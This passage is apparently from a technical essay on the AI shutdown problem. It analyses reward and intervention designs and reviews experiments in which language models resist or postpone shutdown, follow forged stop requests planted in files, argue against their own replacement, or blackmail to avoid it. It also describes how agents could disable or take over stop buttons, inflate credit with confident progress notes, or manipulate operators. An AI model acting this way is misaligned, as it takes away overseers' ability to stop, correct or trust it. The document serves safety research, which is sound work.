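Richens and Everitt describe a precedent from Li and colleagues, who studied a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. They found that the model's activations represented the state of the board. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even when that board was outside the range of its training games.

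To do the same for a stop, designers would fit a probe, a small program that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations. This is easier in Othello because the moves determine the board, so researchers know the correct answer at every point. A future stop has to be forecast, and it partly depends on what the agent does next. A probe fitted to past runs might detect the panel light, or any passage that mentions stopping, instead of the agent's forecast of a stop. Richens and colleagues add that it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in both together. They also note that a probe may need refitting after the environment or the weights change, so each round of further training could bring back the problem of ontology shift.

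Madapathi measured what can happen when an intervention changes the wrong variable. In one version of the causal model, the network learned its own internal factors, and the software applied an intervention on the third variable, for example, to the third factor, although nothing ensured that the two corresponded. With 10 variables, the violation score was 0.68, worse than for any of the models without a graph, compared with 0.25 when the factors were the observed variables themselves. The score fell to 0.34 when the software instead overwrote the intended variable in the model's predicted observations.

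Designers could intervene on outputs whose meaning they know. A language-model agent could write down its forecast, and software could replace any predicted stop with "no stop" before the model chooses an action. But this works only if the choice depends on the written forecast, and the network may also compute its own forecast from the rest of the text.

An edit to activations can also miss a route. Suppose the agent expects a stop with probability 0.5, and this expectation influences its choice through two sets of activations. If the edit blocks only the set that carries 60% of the effect, the agent acts as though the residual stop probability q were 0.2. In the example with two periods of work, it values leaving the button alone at 18 and disabling it at 19, so it disables the button. Blocking both sets removes that motive but may leave the agent unable to recognise a real stop request,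 which is another reason to keep the halting code outside the network.

### Credit for interrupted episodes

Designers can also change the reward the agent receives in training rather than intervene in the network. When overseers stop a training episode, the software credits the agent with the reward it would have earned by continuing. This credit serves as the intervention because it removes the stop's effect on the agent's score. The method applies the idea behind Armstrong's compensatory rewards to training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a different reward scheme, DReST, which trains agents to be neutral between longer and shorter episodes instead of compensating them for a stop.

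The credit is an estimate, and any error in it gives the agent an incentive to cause or avoid a stop. If continuing is worth 10 and the credit is 12, the agent gains 2 by being stopped. If the credit is 8, the agent gains up to 2 by avoiding a stop, and the full 2 if the stop is otherwise certain. The next table applies this to the example with two periods of work, where overseers press the button half the time and the agent loses 1 by disabling it. The agent can now also give up 0.5 to provoke its overseers into pressing the button.

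| Credit for the lost period | Leave the button | Disable it | Provoke a press | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21 | 19 | 21.5 | Provoking a press |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 19.5 | Leaving the button |
| 8 | 19 | 19 | 17.5 | Leaving and disabling equally |
| 0 | 15 | 19 | 9.5 | Disabling the button |

With these numbers, training favours leaving the button alone only if the credit is between 8 and 11. The range would be narrower if the agent lost less reward by interfering.

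Common training methods for language-model agents make such an estimate necessary. *TRACE* (2026) explains that the reward usually arrives only at the end of an attempt, for example when software checks the final answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, compares several attempts at the same task and does not learn to estimate how well an unfinished attempt is going. A stopped attempt therefore has no reward. Suppose three attempts finish and earn 10 each, and overseers stop a fourth. If the stopped attempt is credited with 12, the group's average is 10.5, so the stopped attempt scores 1.5 above average and training reinforces whatever led to the stop. With a credit of 8, it scores 1.5 below average, and with no credit, 7.5 below.

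Developers already face this choice when they stop attempts early to save computing time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes ESPO, a method that treats the attempts it stops as failures, although 2.7% of them would have succeeded. If overseers' stops went through the same code, training would teach the agent to avoid them. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes Precog-RM, a system that predicts the final reward from the actions and observations so far and gives stopped attempts that prediction as their reward. It is designed for efficiency, but it is close to the compensation that shutdown would require.

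A prediction of this kind can be right on average and still give the agent an incentive to influence it. Suppose the credit is 12 after the agent writes confident progress notes and 8 after it writes candid ones. If both kinds of notes are equally common, the average credit is the correct 10, but training favours confident notes. Because the agent writes part of the record used for the prediction, it can learn to raise the credit without doing better work.

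The timing of the estimate matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version of Armstrong's method that calculates the compensation once the agent reaches the point where people can press the button. The agent may then still gain by avoiding that point. Suppose overseers question an agent for an hour before stopping it, and the delay reduces the value of its remaining work from 10 to 8. Compensation calculated when the button is pressed would be 8, but the agent would have received 10 by avoiding its overseers. The paper suggests setting the compensation to the value the agent would have expected if it had avoided the shutdown.

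For a planner, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* requires designers to calculate the compensation using the agent's own estimate of the world, even where it is wrong. If the agent believes the second period is worth 12, giving it the true value of 10 leaves it with a reason to avoid the stop. Nobody can reliably read this estimate from a language model's weights. During training, designers can match the compensation to the rewards that finished episodes receive, but after training the agent receives no compensation, and its behaviour depends on what it has learned.

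If stops are rare in training, the agent may have learned little about how to respond to them. If overseers interrupt one training episode in a thousand, crediting that episode with 8 instead of 10 lowers the average score by only 0.002. The error then has little effect on training, but a correct credit would have little effect too, so the agent's response to a stop will come mostly from habits it formed in other situations.

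An accurate credit can also reward misconduct. If overseers stop an agent because it is deleting files it should have kept, an agent that gets full credit for finishing the task loses nothing by provoking the stop. Designers would need a separate penalty for the deletion. The credit also gives the agent no reason to prepare for a stop or to build helpers that can be stopped, a weakness Carey and Everitt find in utility indifference generally.

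### How learning algorithms treat an overridden action

Some learning algorithms supply the credit automatically. Suppose an agent is about to continue working, which is worth 10, and an overseer replaces this action with a halt worth 0. In Langlois and Everitt's comparison of algorithms, Q-learning still uses the 10 to value the previous action, while evolution strategies use the 0.

The Sarsa algorithm normally values an action by the next action the agent takes, but when an overseer steps in, the executed action differs from the intended one. Virtual Sarsa uses the intended action and its value of 10, while Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action and its value of 0. In the grid world with an off switch, Virtual Sarsa's final policy left the switch alone, as Q-learning's did, while Empirical Sarsa learned to disable it. Virtual Sarsa ignores interruptions even though it learns about the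 policy it follows, which contradicts an earlier hypothesis that algorithms ignore interruptions only if they can learn about one policy while following another, as Q-learning does.

Empirical Sarsa also avoided oversight in the experiment where a supervisor aborts real tasks if the program would exploit a flaw in simulation. In all 100 runs, it chose the simulation, where no supervisor interfered, and exploited the flaw for a reward of 1, less than it would have earned by doing the task properly in reality.

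*'Indifference' methods* connects these results to Armstrong's compensation. Ordinary Sarsa needs a correction equal to the value of the intended action minus the value of the executed one, scaled by the learning rate and the discount on future reward. In the example, the difference is 10 − 0 = 10. Q-learning needs no correction because it never uses the executed action's value.

However, Q-learning still uses an estimated value. The proof that it ignores interruptions assumes that the program tries every action in every state repeatedly. If overseers always halt the agent at the start of the second period when the button works, it never learns what continuing there would earn, and its estimate stays at the designers' initial value. If that value is 8, the agent estimates that leaving the button alone is worth 18 and disabling it is worth 19.

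Langlois and Everitt's analysis applies to any method that searches for the policy with the highest total reward, though they did not test language models. Training that scores a language-model agent on its whole attempt resembles evolution strategies in this respect. Stopping the agent lowers its score unless the designers add reward to compensate.

Designers must also decide which interruptions call for an intervention. In Langlois and Everitt's other grid world, the Q-learning agent drank the whisky because the experiment treated the resulting random moves as overridden actions. It would have learned to avoid the whisky if the experiment had treated those moves as part of the environment. Training software for a language-model agent must make the same distinction. If it credits every halted attempt, the agent has no reason to avoid crashing its own machine. If it treats an overseer's stop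 as a crash and gives no credit, training favours disabling the button.

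## What experiments show about how language-model agents treat stop requests

A stop request usually reaches a language-model agent as text, and the agent may not recognise it as an order to stop, or may recognise it and carry on working. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment that records these two failures separately. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini check the health of a server by running several commands. After the first or second command, they receive a stop request, for example at the end of the command's output. The experiment counts an agent as having stopped if it runs no further commands, and as having acknowledged the request if its text refers to it. Control runs without a stop request confirm that the agent would otherwise have finished the job.

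Most shutdown tests report only one rate of resistance or non-compliance, which can include both kinds of failure.

### A shutdown notice in the middle of a quiz

The best-known test comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. The latest version, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would shut it down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

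*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to accept it. When the user's message told them to comply, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 did so in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its resistance rate only to 67%, while telling it that the instruction to comply took priority over every other lowered the rate to 2%.

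Developers put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message, and they generally intend these instructions to take priority over that message. Yet most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to accept it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), with 1,000 runs for each condition. To comply, the model had to ask for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

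| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown order arrives only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

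o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also complied every time in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

The 7% covers only the runs in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any other response as a failure, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference. Gemini did not fight the shutdown in all of the other 93% of runs. It often tried to save its results or submit its answers early. Sometimes it recognised the order and meant to obey, but took no action because it mistakenly thought that was how to accept a shutdown.

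BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* was a one-week replication that used Palisade's code and measure of resistance. It tested o4-mini 100 times per condition. When the instruction to accept a shutdown was in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With DeepMind's clearer wording, it resisted in none of the 100 runs, though this is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

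### Ambiguity, the unfinished task and authority

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted because a user had given them conflicting instructions to finish the quiz and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. The results with clearer instructions support this reading, but those instructions both stated which order took priority and explained how to comply, so the two effects can't be separated. The instructions could also have worked without resolving any confusion. A commenter on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* argues that the models may already understand that avoiding shutdown helps them finish, and just give more weight to an explicit order. Both explanations predict full compliance once the order is strong enough.

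The run in which the shutdown comes after the quiz tests whether models value their own survival. If they did, they should resist then too, and they don't. But an agent that cares only about finishing its task would also comply, so the result doesn't count against a drive to finish the task. In the example with two periods of work, an ordinary planner whose second period is worth nothing leaves the stop button alone because it expects 10 from doing so and 9 from disabling it. Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to something like a drive to finish the task.

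An unfinished task may not explain every case of resistance. Another commenter cites an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed an executive to prevent their replacement, even though the models had no explicit goal and the new system would have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning and doubts about whether the situation was real.

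A third explanation is that the models misjudged who was entitled to stop them. The quiz came from the user, but the shutdown notice appeared in a command's output, where a careful agent should distrust instructions. However, moving the instruction into the system prompt did not reduce resistance, as it should have if models simply obeyed the highest-ranking source. Neither experiment gave the models a way to check who had sent the notice, so the results don't show whether the models resisted because they doubted its source or because they were reluctant to stop.

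*Revisiting the shutdown problem* warns against drawing broad conclusions from one task in which no model could do significant harm. It also attributes the problem largely to Grok 4. That is true of the results with the instruction in the user's message, but o4-mini disobeyed 23.4% of the time when the same kind of instruction was in the system prompt.

### Stop requests inserted into recorded work

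*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, covers a wider range of tasks. Its software takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off at a chosen point, adds a stop request and asks a model to continue. The experimenters used 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs; Terminal-Bench 2, where they work at a command line; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in every recording, for 63,000 tests. The software blocked further commands, so the tests measure what a model tried to do next.

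A model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first ask for a check that the request was authentic. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

These figures leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or badly formatted ones. For an overseer, a missing reply may be better than a refusal, but it doesn't count as stopping. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a non-compliance rate of zero on Terminal-Bench but stopped in only 93.9% of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a non-compliance rate of 8.5% and stopped in 71.5% of tests.

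The experimenters also had another AI system label the reason each model gave for not complying. The main reasons were:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop but selects "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
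| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Only the second and third rows clearly describe a model that understood the order and chose to continue. A model that reads the request as a deadline has misunderstood it. For example, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget, it decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. A model that agrees to stop but selects "postpone" has understood the order but misused the controls. That mistake accounts for 46% of the labelled failures on SWE-chat after the plainest request, "Stop now, please", which had the highest non-compliance rate there. Not counting those cases as failures would lower the rate from about 2.7% to 1.5%. When a model gives no reason for continuing, we can't tell from its words whether it noticed the request.

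Non-compliance was lowest on all three sources when the message said the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes, which is some evidence for a drive to finish the task. Continuing achieves nothing in that case, as in DeepMind's test with the shutdown after the quiz. The effect of timing is harder to interpret. DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of a recording to 6.1% near the end, where models more often said they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% to 2.9% between the same points, mostly because it called fewer requests suspicious.

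### Real and forged requests

A forged stop request can use exactly the same words as a real one, so the text is a proxy for the stop signal, like the light on the stop button's panel. A model that has learned to stop whenever it reads such words is responding to the proxy, but in ordinary records its behavior looks the same as responding to its overseers. A forged request separates the two because it contains the words without an overseer having decided to stop the model.

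*ShutdownMod* includes such a test. In a set of Terminal-Bench runs with no authenticity check, the experimenters hid a stop request inside files and query results that the agent read while working. The request claimed that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. In other runs, they added the same message to the end of the terminal's output and treated it as genuine. A comparison of the two shows how much each model relied on the message's position:

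| Model | Stopped when the message followed the terminal's output | Stopped when the message was inside a file or query result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82% | 0% |

The first column comes from about 50 runs per model and the second from 32. Fable 5 separated the two cases almost perfectly, while Gemini mostly stopped in both. But a message's position is also a proxy for whether it is genuine. The genuine message differed only in coming after the terminal's output, so an attacker who could write there would probably have stopped every model in the table.

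A cryptographic signature is a better guide because copying the words does not reproduce it. In *ShutdownMod*'s main runs, the agent's instructions contain a fingerprint that identifies the trusted operator's key. Control software uses that key to sign each request's text, along with the task and the time. If the agent asks for a check, the software reports whether the signature is valid. An outsider can't produce a valid signature without stealing the key.

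Without the check, models generally stopped less often. Missing decisions were scored differently in the two sets of runs, so the share of outright stops is a fairer measure for comparing them than the published non-compliance rates. On Terminal-Bench, that share fell from 94% to 71% for Kimi, from 94% to 77% for Fable 5 and from 74% to 53% for Qwen. It rose from 71.5% to 93.3% for DeepSeek, perhaps because the longer instructions used with the check gave it more ways to send an invalid reply.

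Some models still did not comply after a check confirmed that the stop request was authentic, which rules out doubt about the sender more firmly than the models' own explanations can. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after the software had confirmed the request, and in most of these the model selected "postpone". In one SWE-bench run, Kimi confirmed that a shutdown was authentic, then postponed it because it had finished its fix but not submitted it.

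The main runs don't show whether agents act on the result of the check. Every check completed on the two benchmarks confirmed the request, and the hidden requests came without a check, so an agent that ran the check and ignored the answer could have scored perfectly. Agents can also stop without a check. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped in 99.7% of the main Terminal-Bench runs but got confirmation in only 7%, so a forged request might well have stopped it too.

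Three other studies suggest that the check has to come from outside the conversation:

- *SudoBench* (2026) placed false labels in documents, claiming that a trusted colleague had written them or that the session had extra permissions. The software supplied the true labels, but models still followed the false ones in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did so, while DeepSeek V3.2 did in 11 of its 30 runs.

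- *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes users who claim to be a model's developer. A model may correctly answer that it can't verify this. Some models, when the user then asks for a test, make up their own questions, mark the answers and declare the user verified.

- In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner and opened a new private channel. The agent could not see its earlier suspicions about this person, accepted the name and began preparing a system shutdown.

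The first two don't involve stop requests, but an agent that accepts a false label or a made-up test could accept a forged stop request in the same way. *Agents of Chaos* suggests giving the agent its owner's permanent user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes. This would help on Discord but might not on services without such an ID.

### Judgments about replacement

In other tests, a model gives an opinion or a recommendation about being shut down. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company is deciding whether to replace one AI system with another that performs slightly better on average. Each model judged the same figures twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible successor. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which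 the model argued for keeping the old system in the first role and for replacing it in the second. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40% for 13 models.

As a control, the models also judged the figures from an outsider's position. Their recommendations in the role of the successor generally matched these neutral judgments, but models with high self-preservation rates often departed from them in the role of the system in use. The bias therefore came mainly from resisting replacement.

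Migliarini and colleagues then added a sentence to the instructions of two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering:

| Added sentence | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

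The reasoning version's rate had a standard deviation of 14.9 percentage points across repeated runs when nothing was added. Only the order to accept replacement changed the rate by clearly more than that. In the ordinary version, the same order cut the rate by more than half, but the model still favoured itself in both roles in almost a third of the scenarios.

A low rate of resistance does not necessarily show good judgment. In tests by Migliarini and colleagues that used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including some with lower scores. The model may defer to whoever proposes a change, and an agent with that habit might also obey a forged stop request.

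*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 conversations. The models averaged 4.24 out of 5 on corrigibility, which covers accepting correction and shutdown, and this was their highest score among six categories. But one published example is a question about whether the model would like its developers to remove a kill switch, and a model can give the approved answer to that and still finish its task after a real stop request.

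### When the agent suspects a test

Models released in late 2026 often suspect that they are being tested, and an agent with that suspicion may treat a stop request as part of the test. This had already happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply immediately, it wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. With an advance instruction to comply, that share rose to 89%, but far fewer runs failed, so runs with both a failure and this doubt fell from about 31% to 14% of all runs. Gemini recognised that the notice was about shutdown but was unsure whether its overseers wanted it to obey.

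A model that suspects it is being tested could also comply more often if it decides that the examiners want it to stop. *ShutdownMod* had two other models rate how much its transcripts looked like tests, from 0 (real use) to 1 (an evaluation). Transcripts from the two benchmarks averaged 0.95 and 0.98. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to a collection of real conversations. The models under test may have judged the tests differently.

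### What behaviour can reveal about a stop variable

These experiments mainly test what an agent does after a stop request or shutdown notice arrives, whereas the intervention do(B = unpressed) is meant to change the plans it makes before then. *ShutdownMod* acknowledges that an agent would count as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never sending a request. In the causal designs' terms, such an agent has a working trigger but no effective edit.

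A test of the edit would have to vary how likely the agent thinks a stop is. Experimenters could tell the agent with two periods of work that its overseers will press the button with probability p. As in the earlier calculation, an ordinary planner would give up 1 unit to disable the button when p is above 0.1, while one planning under do(B = unpressed) never would.

An agent that ignored the information about p, or never connected the button with its reward, would also leave the button alone. Experimenters could check for this by giving the agent an easy way to prepare for a stop, such as saving unfinished work. If the agent saves its work more often as p rises, its choices depend on something that functions like a stop variable. But a successful edit would also remove this pattern, because the edited agent plans as though no stop will come and so behaves just like an agent that never learned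 to expect one.

To tell these two agents apart, experimenters would need to test the same agent before and after the edit. If it disabled the button at high values of p before the edit but not afterwards, the edit must have changed something that its choice depended on. The edit might still have damaged the agent's planning in general, so a second test could replace the button press with a network failure that is just as likely and loses just as much reward. If the edit affected only the stop variable, the agent should still give up 1 unit to prevent the network failure whenever p is above 0.1.

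## Designs that rely less on the world model

An agent might leave its stop button alone, without any edit to its world model, if it took a press as evidence that people would be better off with it stopped. Its designers would then not have to find the stop variable or cut the arrows into it. Other designs also avoid the edit. They set conditions on the agent's behaviour, make it indifferent to how long it runs, or rank obedience above its task. Each design removes some of the assumptions behind do(B = unpressed) but adds others.

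### A stop as evidence about what people want

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent tries to maximise a person's reward but doesn't know exactly what the person values, so it learns from what they do and say. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that such an agent can have a reason to accept a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that stopping is the better choice. A typed command is as informative as a button press, so the agent has the same reason to preserve both, even if its designers thought of only one.

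David Thorstad defends a broader version of this idea in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He argues that a shutdown request is a credible warning of catastrophe, especially if people can express how worried they are, and that many agents would prefer to stop after hearing it. He compares these agents to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what happens if programmers make a mistake in the agent's reward function. In one game, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, the programmers make a sign error, and the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

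An agent with the correct formula follows the person's orders and earns the person about 1.5 on average. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, depending on θ, and the safe action is worth only 1. It assumes that people choose at random less than 1% of the time and otherwise order the better action. Since neither value of θ would make the safe action better, it treats an order to take the safe action as a random choice and learns nothing from it. It still considers both values of θ equally likely, so it expects an average of 28 from the risky action.

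In 5% of games, the agent is faulty and θ = 1, and the person loses 50. Even if the person always gives the right order, the average result is about 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−24) = −1.05. Carey then adds a shutdown button that people can use after the agent has started on the risky path but before the harm occurs. The button does not improve the result, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty agent expects at least 2 from continuing.

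This agent wants to serve the person and updates its beliefs correctly, so for Thorstad's argument to work, an agent must care about people and also have a model that includes the possibility that the warning describes. A CIRL agent therefore doesn't need a labelled stop variable, but it needs a correct model of how people's orders relate to their values.

### Carey's verified module

In the next version of the game, the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down when ordered. The person can order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A correct agent takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty agent still has the sign error and ignores the first order, but it shuts down at the second and earns 0. The average is 0.9.

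The loss occurs again if the agent can reach the same reward by a path that avoids the button. The faulty agent takes that path because people sometimes order a shutdown by mistake.

Carey concludes from these games that a shutdown button should not depend on the designers having written the whole prior, the reward function and the list of actions without a critical error, because people need the button most when other safeguards have failed. An agent cannot in practice be uncertain about everything that might matter, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

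Carey proposes a small module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the agent, with code simple enough to verify rigorously. The agent should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Both conditions should hold even if the designers have made large errors elsewhere. He thinks that such a system is feasible within CIRL but doesn't construct one.

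Verifying the module's code shows only that the module halts the agent when it receives a command. An ontology shift in the agent doesn't affect that code, but the module won't receive a command sent by another route. The conditions on incentives are harder to verify because they concern the rest of the agent, as the path around the button shows.

Testing the agent's predictions would not necessarily reveal the danger. Carey considers a safeguard in which the agent obeys orders for a trial period, then acts on its own judgment only if its model predicted the orders accurately. Suppose the agent's concepts change so that its model represents shutting down and carrying on as the same action. The agent correctly predicts that people will always choose this action, so it passes the trial. Afterwards, it carries on whenever it selects the action, and could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

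### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define safe shutdown by what the agent and its overseers do, without specifying how the agent plans. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if people request a shutdown, the agent and all its helpers shut down. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request and S = 0 is a complete shutdown.
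- Vigilance: the agent's behaviour leaves people able and willing to request a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off if it continued.
- Caution: shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least 0 for people, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

The do-operator here is part of the test and does not give the agent a false belief. It means the agent must obey a request to stop even in situations where its overseers would not normally make one.

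Together, these conditions guarantee that the agent's expected value to people is at least 0. When continuing would be worse than stopping, vigilant people request a stop and the obedient agent shuts down. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The expected value is therefore no lower than if the agent always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping has an expected value of at least 0.

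Suppose an agent's work benefits people by 20 in 80% of runs and harms them by 50 in the rest, and stopping is worth 0. If overseers can recognise the harmful runs and stop them, the average outcome is worth 16. Overseers who can't tell which runs are harmful expect an average of 6 from letting the agent continue, so they count as vigilant even if they never stop it. The guarantee holds in both cases, but in the second, one run in five can still cause serious harm. If the true share of harmful runs is 40%, continuing is worth −8 on average, and overseers who let every run continue because they still believe the share is 20% are no longer vigilant.

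Caution deals with an agent that makes itself indispensable. If the agent took control of a power grid so that shutting the agent down would do people 100 units of harm, a vigilant overseer would tolerate work that did them 50 units of harm.

A second theorem explains why the conditions are so strict. An agent satisfies obedience and vigilance if and only if people do at least as well with it as with an immediate shutdown, however their values and behaviour change, as long as they stay vigilant. For example, a chatbot might manipulate its user and then do the opposite of what the user orders because it has worked out what the user really wants. This can turn out well, but if the user comes to want obedience above all, the chatbot scores −1, while shutting it down would score 0.

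The conditions still permit some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the benefits outweigh the harm, vigilant people need not stop it.

An error in the agent's world model violates the definition only if it changes what the agent does. But it is difficult to build an agent that meets the definition. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that maximises the agent's task reward subject to the three conditions. To apply it, the agent must predict how each plan would affect its overseers' vigilance, and both vigilance and caution depend on what people truly value. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who knew what people truly value could simply have the agent maximise that.

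Carey's sign error would defeat the vigilance condition in this algorithm. The faulty agent believes that continuing is always good for people, so it counts them as vigilant even if they never stop it. The obedience condition is unaffected because it doesn't refer to anybody's values, but it requires the agent to know what a complete shutdown is. Cutting the agent's power is dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and wouldn't stop the work if it has outsourced that work to other agents.

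For vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or training the agent to explain the plan's consequences. For caution, they suggest favouring actions with small or reversible effects. These methods do not need a full account of human values, but the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, which they may not achieve.

### No preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that lack a preference about how long they run. Such an agent has Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down and its length is the time this takes. The agent may prefer ten paperclips to five if both trajectories last an hour, but it has no preference between running for an hour and running for a day. It therefore chooses a length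 at random and then does the best it can within that length.

Preferences of this kind are incomplete, so several theorems that predict resistance to shutdown do not apply to the agent. For example, Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a settled goal will nearly always regard people's power to override it as a disadvantage, but he exempts agents like Thornley's.

In most real situations, the agent can't choose an exact length. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes the agent ignore how probable each length is. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give the rule for two actions X and Y that can lead to the same finite set of lengths. The agent chooses X if

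Σ<sub>l</sub> u(X | l) > Σ<sub>l</sub> u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the trajectory has length l.

The agent with two periods of work is stopped after either the first period or the second. Suppose disabling the button leaves a tiny chance of an early stop, so either stopping time is possible whichever action the agent takes. Leaving the button alone is worth 10 with an early stop and 20 without one, for a total of 30. Disabling it is worth 9 with an early stop and 19 without one, for a total of 28, so the agent leaves the button alone.

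The probability of a stop doesn't appear in these sums. If overseers can also send a typed command, the totals are still 30 and 28 however often they use it. There is no threshold for q, and a longer job doesn't make the agent more willing to interfere. Thornley's rule has a clear advantage over do(B = unpressed) here.

The agent still has to represent when it will be shut down. Suppose overseers shut it down by cutting off its access to a server, but its program keeps running with nothing to do. If the agent treats its trajectory as continuing, every run has the same length. Leaving the access controls alone is worth 15 and disabling them is worth 19, so it disables them. Spreading the work over ten machines can cause the same failure. If the agent considers itself shut down only when the last machine halts, and one machine never receives the stop message, then pressing the shutdown button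 does not shorten its trajectory.

Another weakness of the rule is that u(X | l) is conditional on the length, as if the agent had observed it. Suppose the second period is now worth 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and overseers press the button half the time regardless of the coin. Leaving the button alone is worth 10 with an early stop and 15 without one, a total of 25. The agent can give up 1 unit to install a device that takes over the button and presses it only on tails. This is worth 9 with an early stop and 19 without one, a total of 28, so the rule favors installing the device.

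The agent therefore installs the device and takes control of the button from its overseers. The overall probability of a stop remains 0.5, so the agent has chosen which runs end early without making a longer run more likely. Soares and colleagues found a similar fault in Armstrong's correction. An intervention on the button would prevent the fault here.

### Training and testing neutral agents

Cullen and colleagues train such agents with the DReST reward scheme. The agent faces the same task many times in a row without remembering its earlier attempts. The scheme divides the agent's reward by the highest reward possible for the run length it chose, so a run doesn't earn more just for being longer. It then multiplies this ratio by λ<sup>a − (i−1)/k</sup>, where i is the number of the attempt, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths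 and λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the longer of two run lengths in its first two attempts. On the third attempt, the multiplier is 0.9 for the longer run and about 1.11 for the shorter one. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so it learns to choose at random.

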